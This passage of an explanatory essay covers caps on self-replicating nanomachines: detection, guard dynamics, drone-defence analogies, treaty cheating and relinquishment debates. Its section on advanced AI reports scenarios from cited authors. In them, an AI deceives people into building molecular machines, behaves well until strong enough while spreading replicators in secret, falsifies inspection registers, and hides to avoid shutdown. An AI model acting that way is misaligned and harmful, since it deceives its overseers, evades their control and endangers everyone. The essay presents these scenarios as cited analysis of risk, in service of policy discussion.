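In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a message to a mailing list, Hal Finney (2000) welcomed Freitas's numbers but rejected his conclusion. He called the 20-month scenario absurd because it assumes replicators that hide from climatologists while consuming cities. He also doubted the figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram, since plants need only 38 and replicators designed for stealth would presumably save energy. At 10 megajoules, the seven months for a rise of 19°C would shrink to about three weeks. The seabed threshold would also rise tenfold, because each kilogram of machines would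 give off a tenth of the heat.

Robert Bradbury (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, replied to these points. He had reviewed the paper before publication, and agreed that people would notice sooner than 20 months, a figure meant only as a limit. On energy, he argued that a machine can give off less heat only by working more slowly, and that early nanotechnology would be less efficient than cells, which have evolved for billions of years. If he is right, a designer has to choose between a cool replicator and a fast one. Nobody has built either, so the size of this trade-off is unknown.

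Finney then described a harder case, in which an attacker spends many months releasing seeds coated in rock dust, and they settle in billions or trillions of places before any of them starts to grow. If a trillion seeds started at once, they would reach the seabed threshold in about nine hours instead of 20. *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, a later essay, similarly calculates that once the seeds have spread, 50 doublings would multiply each one a thousand trillion times in about 90 minutes.

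Bradbury objected that deserts, polar regions and oceans could not support such growth, so the attack would appear as local hot spots that satellites could find. According to a later message in the thread, there could still be billions of these hot spots, and at Freitas's fastest replication rate, the heat output would rise from enough for 4°C of warming to enough for 100°C in about ten minutes. Freitas's equation supports this, since the increase takes only about five doublings of 100 seconds each. The heat limit would slow the replicators only after the temperature had killed everyone.

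Other participants doubted that satellites could see enough. Bradbury thought that the infrared sensors of 2000 could already detect very small hot spots, and that with enough monitoring people would know about any release of replicators the same day. Eugene Leitl (2000) replied that such detection requires a clear line of sight, enough equipment to watch the whole surface, and replicators that don't try to hide at first. He wanted sensors spread across the landscape. Bradbury conceded that much depends on whether the machines were designed to evade detection.

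Bradbury had also suggested a chemical alarm, which Freitas left out of the paper. Briefcase-sized mass spectrometers, which identify molecules by their mass, would sample air and water around the world and report by satellite, much as seismometers are used to detect nuclear tests. Bradbury expected replicators to release gases such as nitrogen oxides as they converted living matter, so a population could stay hidden only by keeping its emissions within natural variation. That would be hard only for a large population, so chemical monitoring, like heat monitoring, could miss a small population that exceeds a cap.

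Freitas and Merkle later restated the case for more monitoring and early detection, and argued that blocking research would leave people without defences. In *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship" of the Existential Ecophagic Risk*, Freitas proposed to study whether molecular assemblers can work reliably enough at room temperature, since the danger exists only if they can.

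### Searching for the machines themselves

A census could find much smaller populations than a heat sensor could. Inspectors, or more likely their own nanobots, would collect samples of water, soil and air and examine the particles in them. This is difficult because there are so many natural particles of similar size. These are some of the densities Freitas gives.

| Place | Natural particles | Number per cubic metre |
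|---|---|---|
| Sea | colloids of 0.1 micrometres | 7 × 10^14 |
| Sea | cyanobacteria of 1 micrometre | 10^10 |
| Topsoil | aerobic bacteria | 2 × 10^13 |
| Country air | dust | 2 × 10^7 |
| Worst city air | dust | 1.5 × 10^8 |

At the seabed threshold, each square metre of sea floor would hold about 20 million machines. If they stayed within a millimetre of the bottom, they would be about as common there as natural cells of their size or larger, and a drop of water there would contain hundreds of them. If they spread through four kilometres of water instead, the cyanobacteria would outnumber them by about two million to one, given these densities.

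Sampling becomes very difficult at the numbers a cap would allow. For a 95% chance of catching at least one machine, inspectors need a sample that would contain three on average. If 10^15 machines were spread evenly through the ocean, that would take four million litres of seawater, more than an Olympic swimming pool holds. The sample would also contain some 40 trillion cyanobacteria, so a test that mistook just one in a billion of them for a machine would raise about 40,000 false alarms. If there were only a billion machines, inspectors would need to examine four cubic kilometres of water.

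Freitas noted that dust monitors in chip factories routinely measure about ten particles per cubic metre. He thought more discriminating monitors might detect airborne replicators at less than a hundred-millionth of the population that would black out the sky. In his gray dust scenario, this would lengthen the warning from three and a half hours to about 14 hours. But even in the countryside, the monitors would have to find about five machines among 20 million dust particles in each cubic metre of air.

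Biologists already search for living things in a similar way. Animals shed DNA into their surroundings, and a laboratory can filter a water sample and use a chemical reaction called PCR to copy a chosen sequence until there is enough to measure. A good test can detect a few copies in a tube. US wildlife officials use this method to look for invasive carp near the Great Lakes. A positive result does not always mean a live fish is present, because birds and boats can also carry carp DNA. Environmental DNA also gives only a rough idea of how many fish there are, so it suits a ban better than a cap.

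PCR could detect engineered mosquitoes or bacteria if the inspectors know a sequence to look for, but a diamond-like nanobot has no DNA to copy. An inspector might instead culture a sample, as microbiologists do, so that any replicators in it multiply until they can be detected. In a sealed vessel with suitable feedstock, one replicator that doubled every 1,000 seconds would become a billion in about eight hours, and together they would give off a measurable 0.3 watts. The vessel would have to be very secure, and the test would miss machines that were dormant or needed a component the inspector did not know to supply.

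Freitas also considered continuous monitoring. Examining every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year, at 100 seconds per cell, would take about 10^21 nanobots. They would fill 1,000 cubic metres and use ten gigawatts, about 0.1% of the power people generated at the time. He calculated that they would find a milligram of replicators in a redwood tree within a tenth of a second.

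These monitors could detect populations on the scale of a cap. If each replicator sat in a cell that a monitor visited once a year on average, a population that doubled every 1,000 seconds would typically meet its first monitor at around 20,000 machines, about four hours after a single release. But the monitoring fleet would have a billion times as many machines as the cap of 10^12 allows, and someone would have to oversee it.

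Finney objected that the paper pairs defenders who can inspect every cell on the planet with attackers less efficient than green plants. By the time anyone could build such an inspection fleet, he wrote, replicators "could have wiped out the world ten times over". Bradbury answered that monitoring would begin with heat and gas sensors and improve along with the threat. This plan is reasonable if both sides advance together, but an early attacker would face only the crude sensors.

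Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000), a writer on artificial intelligence, asked why replicators could not detect the monitors and hide. Bradbury thought that machines of this size would usually have to touch to recognise each other, so they would detect each other at the same moment and the monitor could then call for help. Neither considered that replicators could hide more simply in a sealed jar, where they would never meet a monitor because the monitors visit living cells.

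### Purchases, laboratories and informants

To find a hidden jar of self-replicating machines, investigators would have to look for the people who filled it. Investigators have uncovered secret weapons work before by tracing purchases. In 1995, UN inspectors in Iraq could not account for about 17 of the 39 tonnes of bacterial growth medium that the country had imported, while its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. That July, Iraq admitted producing biological weapons agents.

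A replicator programme might need far less. The 10^15 machines treated earlier as a dangerous number weigh about three kilograms, so their feedstock would fit in a shopping bag. If they doubled once a day, they would give off about as much heat as a large electric heater. An owner could also start with one machine and let it consume the material it was designed to use. Freitas thought the greatest near-term danger might come from simple replicators that consume a single common material that is uniform and rich in energy, such as asphalt or tyre rubber. Their feedstock would not appear in purchase records, so he suggested inspecting and decontaminating such materials regularly.

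Bradbury argued that equipment is no easier to control. The atomic force microscope, for example, feels a surface with a fine tip and can push atoms around. Its key parts are piezoelectric crystals, which change shape when a voltage is applied. To control the microscopes, a government would have to restrict the crystals, and then the common elements used to grow them. He was arguing against a ban, which has to stop every buyer, but a reporting rule could still be useful if it exposed a few careless buyers.

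Developing a self-replicating machine leaves more traces than producing copies of it. Freitas expected that a replicator able to consume the biosphere could emerge only after long and deliberate work, or perhaps from experiments meant to evolve artificial life. A long programme needs specialists, money and laboratories, and it produces many failed prototypes. A halt in publication can also reveal it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb. Once a replicator works, most of these traces can disappear, because its owner needs only one machine and something to feed it.

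Some of the best evidence comes from people inside a programme, such as the defector who revealed the scale of the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons work. If each of n people has an independent chance p of informing on a project within a year, then

chance of at least one informant = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person has a 1% chance of informing in a given year, and each decides independently, a project of 500 people has a 99% chance of producing an informant within a year, while a project of ten has a chance of less than 10%. In practice, people's decisions are not independent, since loyalty and fear spread through a group, but larger projects are still more likely to produce an informant. Machines that need no operators and build their own copies reduce the number of people who know the secret. Rewarding informants would raise the chance that each person informs, and would probably cost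 much less than a worldwide census.

### Drone workshops

Makers of small armed drones can hide them with little more than a roof, even though the drones are hundreds of thousands of times longer than a nanobot is wide.

In June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with drones hidden in trucks inside Russia. President Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones and took more than 18 months to prepare, and that its office in Russia was next door to a regional headquarters of the FSB, the Russian security service.

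A drone workshop needs little space or power. If one worker can assemble a drone from bought parts in two hours, ten workers can make 40 in an eight-hour day and 10,000 in 250 working days. Folded or packed flat, at nine litres each, those 10,000 drones would fit in two shipping containers. Building them would take 40,000 motors. An order that size from an unknown company would stand out, but it would be small compared with lawful demand. A country that makes four million four-motor drones a year uses that many motors in less than a day.

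Explosives may be easier to trace, because many countries license their sale. A builder would need 14 tonnes of them to arm 10,000 drones with the 1.4-kilogram payload of a Kargu-2. The same number of Russell's imagined quadcopters, with three-gram charges, would need only 30 kilograms, so tracing explosives works least well for the smallest weapons.

A cap on drones could include a margin for a few workshops that investigators miss, because a hidden workshop that makes 40 drones a day adds to the total at a steady rate. No such margin would work for replicators that double every 1,000 seconds, since a single overlooked machine could have a billion descendants in about eight hours.

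## Destroying machines above the cap

Once inspectors find machines above a cap, someone has to remove them. A cooperative owner can hand them over, and a controller can cut the power to machines that depend on it. If neither works, the remaining option is to destroy them. Most proposals for destroying nanobots would use other machines.

### Shields and predators

In *Engines Of Creation*, Drexler called this kind of automated defence an "active shield" because it would attack replicators, not just block them as a wall would. He compared it to an immune system. It would protect the biosphere from replicators that escaped from a laboratory or were released on purpose. The 1980 NASA team had already proposed predator machines that take other machines apart.

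The Lifeboat Foundation, a charity concerned with threats to human survival, has a programme called NanoShield, which grew partly out of Drexler's warning about grey goo and Freitas's calculations. *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008) mentions laser platforms in orbit and huge curtains of "utility fog", a proposed swarm of tiny robots that can link together. The foundation did not expect to pay for either in the near future. The fund's first goal was Freitas's proposed study of whether molecular assemblers work at room temperature. He already had preliminary evidence that diamond-building assemblers may be too unreliable. If they are, a shield against diamond-like replicators would be unnecessary, so it makes sense to do the study before designing one.

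The Lifeboat Foundation still lists NanoShield, version 0.90.2.13, among its programmes. A separate programme looks for ways to detect attacks while someone is still planning them, and another proposes bunkers in case the shield fails.

### How many replicators can guards hold?

The NASA team argued that a supply of predators that grows only linearly can control prey that grow exponentially, if destruction is much faster than replication. A simple equation can test this:

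dN/dt = rN − kP

Here N is the number of replicators and r is their growth rate, which is 0.69 per day if they double daily. P is the number of predators, or guards, and k is the number of replicators each guard destroys per day. If 1,000 guards destroy 100 each, they remove 100,000 replicators per day. Births then equal losses when N = kP/r, or about 144,000.

That balance is unstable. Any difference between the population and 144,000 doubles every day, in whichever direction it started.

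| Replicators at the start | Result with 1,000 guards |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | none left in under two days |
| 140,000 | none left after about five days |
| 150,000 | 6 million after ten days |
| 200,000 | 57 million after ten days |

Guards who destroy machines at a constant rate therefore can't keep a population at a chosen number. They either eliminate it or lose control of it. To enforce a cap of 100,000, they would have to stop when the population fell to 100,000 and start again when it rose above that, so someone would have to keep counting the machines.

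If factories add s new guards every day, the largest starting population that the guards can defeat is

(k/r) × (P + s/r)

With 1,000 new guards a day, this limit rises from 144,000 to about 352,000. Even if production never stops, it helps only as much as 1,443 extra guards on the first day, because guards that arrive later face a much larger population. The NASA team was right that a supply of guards that grows linearly can be enough, but only if the population starts below the limit. Faster destruction raises the limit in proportion but never removes it. If the replicators double every 1,000 seconds, the original 1,000 guards can contain only about 1,670 of them.

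### Guards that arrive late

Suppose a breach begins with 1,000 replicators that double daily, and each guard destroys 100 a day. The number of guards needed to stop the growth doubles with each day of delay.

| Delay in days | Replicators | Guards needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 7 |
| 7 | 128,000 | 890 |
| 10 | 1 million | 7,100 |
| 20 | 1 billion | 7.3 million |
| 30 | 1.1 trillion | 7.4 billion |

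At 1,000 seconds per doubling, the population would complete all 30 doublings in a little over eight hours, and each row would need 86 times as many guards. Nobody could design, approve and build a guard force in that time, so it would have to exist before the breach.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought that the defence would need its own replicators. *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, a 2005 blog post, reports his view and argues for factories instead. In its example, a self-replicating guard takes an hour to copy itself, and half that time goes to building the parts needed for copying. Starting from one guard, it would take 30 hours to reach a billion. A standing factory with billions of constructors could make its first billion simpler guards, without the copying parts, in half an hour.

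If the factory kept up that rate, the self-replicating guards would overtake its total output after about 36 hours. The post proposes letting the factory build more constructors in an emergency, under a central computer that the factory does not copy. This would keep the guards from replicating, but the factory's capacity would grow exponentially, so a cap on factories would have to allow for that growth.

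Unlike nanobots, factories are also large enough to use radio, so a better method of attack known at one factory could be sent to all the others. Factories can keep stocks of fuel and materials too. But guards made in a factory have to travel to the breach, so the post proposes scattering factories widely to keep the delay short.

### The time it takes to search

The equation assumes that every guard destroys 100 replicators a day no matter how few there are. In reality, guards would have to look for them, and the search takes longer as they become rarer. Ecologists allow for this with a formula that C. S. Holling published in 1959. If each guard can search a fraction a of the territory in a day, then

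replicators destroyed per day = aNP ÷ (1 + aN/k)

When replicators are plentiful, this comes close to kP, as before. When they are rare, it comes close to aNP, and the population shrinks only if aP is greater than r.

If each of the 1,000 guards searches 0.1% of the territory a day, the largest population they can defeat falls from 144,000 to about 44,000. If each searches only 0.05%, they can't reliably defeat even a single replicator, because its descendants would, on average, multiply faster than the guards could find them. This is true even though the guards could destroy 100,000 replicators a day if they knew where to look.

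For replicators that double every 1,000 seconds, the guards would have to search the whole territory about once every 24 minutes. Repeating Freitas's yearly census of living cells that often would take about 2 × 10^25 nanobots instead of 10^21. They would use some 220 terawatts, about 18 times the power people used in 1998 and more than a fifth of his heat budget for the planet.

Guards could be much more effective if sensors directed them to an outbreak, because they would have a smaller area to search. The number of guards needed therefore depends heavily on the monitoring system. A cheap sensor that narrows the search may help more than a guard that destroys machines faster.

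### Evidence from drone defence

Air defences give some idea of how hard it is to destroy large numbers of cheap machines, although drones do not replicate. On the night of 6–7 September 2025, Russia launched about 810 attack drones and decoys at Ukraine. Ukraine's air force said it shot down or jammed 747 of them, or 92%. In the first days of the war with Iran that began in late February 2026, the United Arab Emirates reported destroying more than nine in ten of the Iranian drones it detected.

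These are the defenders' own figures, and the Ukrainian total includes decoys. They also come from countries that had prepared for attacks. When about 20 Russian drones entered Poland a few days after the September attack, NATO aircraft shot down no more than four.

Destroying 92% of drones is a good result, because each survivor can attack only once. If guards destroyed 92% of a population of replicators and then stopped, the survivors would restore it in fewer than four doublings, which would take under four days if they doubled daily and about an hour if they doubled every 1,000 seconds. Starting with a million replicators, guards who destroyed 92% in each round would need about eight rounds to bring the expected number of survivors below one, if the survivors doubled once between rounds.

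The cost of defence depends on the weapon:

cost per drone destroyed = price of interceptor ÷ chance that it succeeds

A Russian attack drone of the Iranian Shahed type is often estimated to cost between $20,000 and $50,000. A modern Patriot missile costs about $4 million, so firing one at each drone costs the defender at least 80 times what the attacker spends. Ukraine has turned to small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars. If one costs $3,000 and succeeds 60% of the time, the defender spends an average of $5,000 per drone destroyed, much less than the attacker paid. In July 2025 President Zelensky called for production of at least 1,000 interceptors a day.

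Defending with cheap guards can therefore be affordable, but drones are in some ways easier to defend against than replicators. Drones take hours to arrive, and Ukraine can track them with radar and thousands of microphones. Replicators could already be spread over a wide area, and the attacker would not have to pay for the copies.

Guards must also recognise which machines they are allowed to destroy. In February 2026, the US military used a laser to shoot down a US Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas, according to members of Congress. A cap would make recognition harder than a ban on every machine of a type, because guards would have to spare the permitted machines, and an exact copy of a permitted machine would carry the same mark.

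### Joy's objection

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, rejected active shields in an essay in Wired (2000). He argued that nothing could prevent a shield from "developing autoimmune problems and attacking the biosphere itself". He also doubted that anyone could build shields in time, and thought that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the threat. As a parallel, he quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who suspected that a total defence against missiles might be possible in a century or so, but that the same technology would produce far worse weapons. Joy proposed giving up the most dangerous technologies instead.

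Later that year, in a remark that Freitas and Merkle quote, he called a shield against ecophagy "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone trying to deploy it. They replied that attempts to block the research would fail and would mainly slow responsible groups working on defences, leaving attackers unopposed. They wanted defences in place beforehand, and compared this to how societies prepare for fire, with equipment ranging from kitchen extinguishers and sprinklers to fleets of aircraft for forest fires.

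Freitas and Merkle also write that Joy "finally admitted" in 2003 that people should give "the good guys a head start". The remark comes from Reiss's (2003) interview with Joy, *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*. Joy was talking about the lessons of the September 11 attacks and did not mention shields. He also said that he stood by everything he had written, so calling the remark a concession is a stretch.

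Their reply is a good argument against giving up research on defences, but it does not address Joy's main point, that the shield itself could go wrong. Unlike a fire engine, a shield could mistake what it is meant to protect for a threat and destroy it.

How serious this danger is depends on whether guards make isolated mistakes or all make the same one. Suppose guards inspect every cell in a person's body once every 24 minutes and wrongly destroy one in every trillion they inspect. A person has about 30 trillion cells and would lose about 660,000 a year, fewer than the body normally replaces in a second. But if every guard had a fault that made it mistake one common type of cell for a replicator, the guards could destroy nearly all of those cells within hours. A shield has to act quickly to be effective, so people would have very little time to stop it.

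A designer could limit the damage by giving each guard enough fuel or material for a fixed number of kills and no ability to copy itself. Then

greatest possible damage = number of guards × kills each can make

Seven billion guards with 100 kills each could destroy at most 700 billion cells or machines, fewer than the number of bacteria in a litre of dense culture. The worldwide patrol of 2 × 10^25 guards would have, for every person alive, hundreds of times the 5 trillion nanorobots that could kill someone in a second. Joy's objection is therefore much stronger against a permanent global patrol than against guards in sealed stores that people release during an outbreak. Stored guards would be safer, but they would take longer to reach the outbreak.

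### A cap on guards

The number of guards would need both a minimum and a maximum. The minimum is rN/k, with an allowance for searching, where N is the size of the largest outbreak the guards must be able to stop. The maximum depends on how much damage people could tolerate if the guards malfunctioned or someone misused them. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no guard force is both effective and safe, and the cap on replicators would have to be lowered. Guards that could replicate would need generation counters or some other built-in limit, and would pose the same risk of escape as the machines they destroy.

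Someone must also decide when to release the guard machines. If replicators double every 1,000 seconds, they can multiply more than a thousandfold during a three-hour meeting. A commander would therefore have to give the guards standing orders to attack when sensors report certain signs. The guards would then be autonomous weapons, and a false alarm could launch them. As a compromise, sensors could release a small local force automatically, but several governments would have to approve anything larger.

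Rival states would have good reason to see guards as weapons. A machine that can take apart any foreign nanobot could also take apart a rival's permitted ones, or the nanofactories that make them. Inspectors might not be able to tell guards from construction machines by their mechanism. In von Neumann's cellular model of a replicator, which Freitas and Gilbreath describe, the same kind of signal turns blank cells into working parts and back again. Mark Gubrud warned in an essay in the archives of the Foresight Institute that openly deploying very advanced weapons on a massive scale would alarm less technologically advanced countries while the time to make decisions shrank. A large stock of guards could cause the same alarm even if its owner meant it only for defence.

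States have capped defences for a similar reason. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited each side to 200 interceptors at two sites, and two years later they reduced this to 100 at one site. Each feared that a rival with a strong defence might strike first and then use that defence to stop the weakened retaliation. The United States left the treaty in 2002, saying it needed defences against attacks by terrorists and smaller hostile states. A cap on guards could come under the same pressure, since a number low enough to reassure two rivals might be too low to stop an outbreak caused by someone else.

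## Enforcement against states, small groups and advanced AI

A cap has to hold against owners who mean to break it. States have secrets to protect and armies that can resist punishment. A small group is hard to find and may not care about the consequences. An advanced AI might design its own machines or falsify the records that inspectors rely on.

### Why a state might cheat

Cheating pays if a state can finish building before its rivals stop it. If G is what the state gains by finishing, L is what it loses if rivals catch it in time, and d is the chance that they do, a state that considers only these will cheat when

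(1 − d) × G > d × L

The chance d depends on how long the breakout takes. Suppose rivals have a 5% chance of discovering the breakout in any month and need three months to act. A discovery in the last three months of the breakout would come too late.

| Time needed to finish | Chance of discovery in time | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 95% | 6% of the gain |
| 2 years | 66% | half the gain |
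| 1 year | 37% | 1.7 times the gain |
| 6 months | 14% | 6 times the gain |
| 3 months or less | none | no penalty is enough |

Replicators that double every day belong in the last row. Rivals there could still threaten to punish the state afterwards, but by then it might be too strong to punish.

A higher cap on ordinary weapons can make cheating less attractive. Fifty hidden warheads would add about 3% to the 1,550 that New START allowed, but under a worldwide ban they would make their owner the only nuclear power. With replicators, however, a higher cap lets a cheating state reach a dangerous number sooner. If the machines double daily, a state with 10^12 permitted machines could reach 10^15, the dangerous number used earlier, in ten days, while a state that started with one hidden machine would need 50.

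### Inspection and military secrets

Rivals could raise the chance of discovering violations by inspecting more, but inspectors also see things that would help an enemy. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main obstacle to limits on weapons. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the rivals keep arming, even though a limit would leave both better off.

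One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons but kept obstructing UN inspectors, fearing that they would learn where its leaders and security forces were. That fear was reasonable, because when the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, they reportedly chose some targets using information from the inspections.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why the problem is worse for some technologies. Inspectors have to look closely when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and close inspection exposes a great deal else if the technology is deeply built into the economy and the armed forces. Agreements are least likely when both conditions hold. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has no civilian use. Small drones would meet both conditions, and so would nanofactories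 if they came into general use.

Past agreements show how far states will go to protect secrets. The sociologist James Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, points out that neither the United States nor Russia would accept "anytime, anywhere" inspections of nuclear sites in the arms treaties of the early 1990s. In 2001 the United States also rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, because it wanted to protect trade secrets and its own research on defence. (Hughes writes that it withdrew from the convention, but it left only the talks on the protocol.)

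Nuclear scientists have worked on a partial remedy called an information barrier, in which a sealed instrument measures a warhead and shows inspectors only a green or red light. A sealed counter could show whether a stock of machines is below the cap without revealing where they are or how they work. Both sides would have to trust the instrument, and it could count only the machines the owner put in front of it.

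### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and secretly broke it for most of two decades. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories disguised as a civilian drug industry. According to Hughes, the programme explored combinations of anthrax, smallpox, plague and Ebola. The convention had no inspectors. A party that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

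In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation, did not get a true one and never took the case to the Security Council. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

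Such a long silence is a reason to doubt that informants will expose a large project. If 30,000 people worked on the programme, each person's yearly chance of informing would have to be about one in 650,000 for the programme to have even a 50% chance of lasting 15 years without an informant. If only 1,000 of them knew enough to be useful, the figure would be one in 22,000. Both are far below the 1% used in the earlier example. The Soviet Union punished informants severely and let few people leave, so informants would be more likely to come forward in an open society.

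The breach brought almost no penalty. Britain and the United States raised it privately because they wanted Soviet cooperation on nuclear weapons and the future of Germany. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992 and ordered it to end. The United States then paid to dismantle a huge anthrax factory in Kazakhstan and to give former weapons scientists other work, which was probably wise but hardly a punishment. Russia never opened its military laboratories to the other two countries. The US government still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme, and in 2020 it restricted exports to several Russian military institutes.

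### Small groups and cheap destruction

A small group cannot veto a complaint or threaten a war, so governments can arrest its members if they find them in time. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if mass destruction became so easy that finding such people in time was the only difficulty. He imagined a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by running an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass.

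His argument runs as follows:

1. Inventors keep drawing new technologies from an urn without knowing in advance what they will do.
2. One of them may let a few people destroy civilisation with materials that everybody can get.
3. Among billions of people, a few would want to do it, whatever the punishment.
4. Nobody can put the invention back in the urn.
5. Civilisation would therefore survive only if governments could stop nearly every attempt before it happened.

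The last step is demanding. If one person in 10 million would make an attempt, a population of 8 billion includes 800 such people. Police who stopped 99% of them would still miss eight. To reduce the chance of even one success to about 1%, police could miss no more than one attempt in 80,000.

Bostrom suggested that such policing might require everyone to wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software would analyze the recordings, and officers would investigate anything suspicious. He wrote that survival might depend on this in a world of that kind, but did not claim to have shown that we live in one.

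There are good reasons to doubt that a small group could build the first free-living nanobot. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s harmed nobody. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than the cult intended. Building such a nanobot would probably be much harder than growing anthrax.

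Surveillance on this scale would also be dangerous. A government that could see everything could suppress all opposition and might never lose power, a danger Bostrom recognised. The system would not stop a plot by the people who ran it. It would also lead to false accusations against many innocent people. If it wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each year, it would flag 800,000, or a thousand for every real plotter.

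Replicators could still be a danger because the person who releases one need not be the person who designed it. Freitas and Merkle compare this to computer viruses, which skilled programmers often publish without releasing, and which "script kiddies" with little skill then release. They describe a program, free on its author's website, that produced a working malicious file after the user ticked a few boxes. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which they quote, thought that grey goo would have almost no military or commercial value, but that blackmailers or irresponsible hobbyists might still want it.

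If design is the hard part, a government can guard the designs and the machines that carry them out, without restricting everyone else. Hughes reports that the biologist George Church proposed this kind of control for DNA synthesisers, which "print" genetic material. Each synthesiser would carry an electronic locator, block dangerous sequences and appear on an international register. Manufacturers would sell them only to approved laboratories. The approach would also suit nanofactories while few people owned them. It would fail once someone had an unrestricted nanofactory that could build another, and Bostrom's argument would then start to apply.

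### An AI that breaks the cap, or enforces it

Nobody has observed an AI system design a physical replicator or hide one. Writers who discuss the possibility are reasoning about systems more capable than any that exist. The AI agents that copied themselves in the tests described earlier copied only software.

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky described how an AI might build molecular machines. It would learn to predict how proteins fold and work out which ones would assemble into a simple machine. It would then email the matching DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, and get someone to mix the results, through payment or deception. The machine would take further instructions, perhaps as sound from a loudspeaker, and build better machines. In Bostrom's version, in *Superintelligence* (2014), the AI would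 behave well until it was strong enough, while its replicators spread in secret to every part of the globe.

The first step no longer sounds far-fetched, because AI systems have predicted the shapes of most known proteins since 2020. Whether the rest could happen quickly is disputed. An AI that needed many failed prototypes, as engineers normally do, would leave the same traces as any other long programme, but one that could get the design right by calculation would leave far fewer. In *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003), the law professor Glenn Reynolds doubted that intelligence has much to do with world domination, observing that the people who rule the world did not get there by being clever. That is a fair objection to treating intelligence as magic, but Yudkowsky's AI needs only enough intelligence to design a molecule and deceive one person.

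Several safeguards in earlier sections depend on the replicator being unintelligent. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, argues that to replicate out of control, a machine would have to inspect and redesign itself and write its own programs. He would prevent this by making its software read-only so that it cannot learn. Read-only software would help against a machine that changes by itself, but not against an AI elsewhere that designs a new machine without the restriction.

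It is unclear what would deter an AI, since it has no business to lose and cannot go to prison. A threat to shut it down works only if it prefers to keep running, and then the threat also gives it a reason to hide. Detection is harder too. Hughes notes that inspectors can visit a weapons laboratory, but that the idea of a "facility" means little for AI research, so monitoring would have to extend through the world's computer networks. An AI that managed the register of machines could enter a false number. People who do not depend on the network could guard against this cheaply by physically counting the machines, if they are large enough to see.

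AI could also help enforce the caps. Hughes expects monitoring for dangerous technology to require highly automated systems with global reach, and Bostrom's tags would be useless without software to analyze the recordings. An AI inspector could act as an information barrier by searching a state's secret factories and reporting only whether it had found a breach. The state would want proof that the inspector could not report anything else, and its rivals would want proof that nobody had trained it to overlook certain buildings. Neither kind of proof exists for today's AI systems.

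One optimistic argument is that an AI would limit its own replicators. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), which tries to explain why astronomers see no alien machines, predicts that a strategic AI would treat uncontrolled replication as a major risk and keep its machines slow, controlled and auditable. This is plausible, since an AI with long-term plans would have reason to stop its machines from drifting away from those plans. But it would choose the number of machines to suit its own plans, and that number could be far above any cap people had set.

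### Relinquishment and its critics

In the essay where he rejected nanobot shields, Bill Joy proposed that people give up the most dangerous technologies by limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". To enforce this, he wanted scientists to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. He was encouraged by the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries, but the Soviet Union expanded its own programme after the Americans had stopped, which weakens the precedent.

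Freitas and Merkle think that relinquishment would disarm only responsible people. They quote Reynolds on a British law of 1875 that barred private experiments with explosives and rockets. Reynolds says that, as a result, German missiles fell on London "rather than the other way around". The example is weaker than it sounds, because the German army paid for the V-2 rocket, and the United States, where Robert Goddard was free to launch rockets privately, had no comparable rocket either.

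The Biological Weapons Convention suggests a better way to judge the claim. It bans weapons but lets countries study diseases and develop vaccines, so a country that obeys it can still prepare a defence. A ban on research would remove that defence, but a ban on building free-living replicators would not have to. Freitas and Merkle support a ban on building. They want to prohibit the most dangerous systems and regulate the rest according to risk, as governments do with explosives, which range from road flares that anyone can buy to nuclear weapons. They disagree with Joy about how much to ban, but both sides would set the number of free-living replicators at zero.

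Hughes shares Joy's fears but thinks governments will never agree to give up technologies with so many peaceful uses. He proposes international agencies that would inspect laboratories and watch for signs of dangerous work. Breaches would lead to penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. He would tax the companies that profit from these technologies to pay for research into safety and defence. He also argues that open societies are easier to police because trade unions and citizens' groups can raise the alarm.

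The weak point in Hughes's proposal is the trigger for enforcement. He admits that the United Nations could not compel Iraq, Iran or North Korea to cooperate with inspectors, and that the search for banned weapons helped to justify the invasion of Iraq, which he calls disastrous. He also concedes that his agencies may sound as quixotic as relinquishment. The agencies would be more effective against small countries and private groups than against nuclear powers, which may be the first to build the machines.

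Reynolds wants much lighter rules. He gives four reasons why a ban on nanotechnology would fail:

- **Definition.** A ban on assemblers alone would allow nearly all the research that leads to them, and a wider one would catch chipmaking and much of biotechnology.
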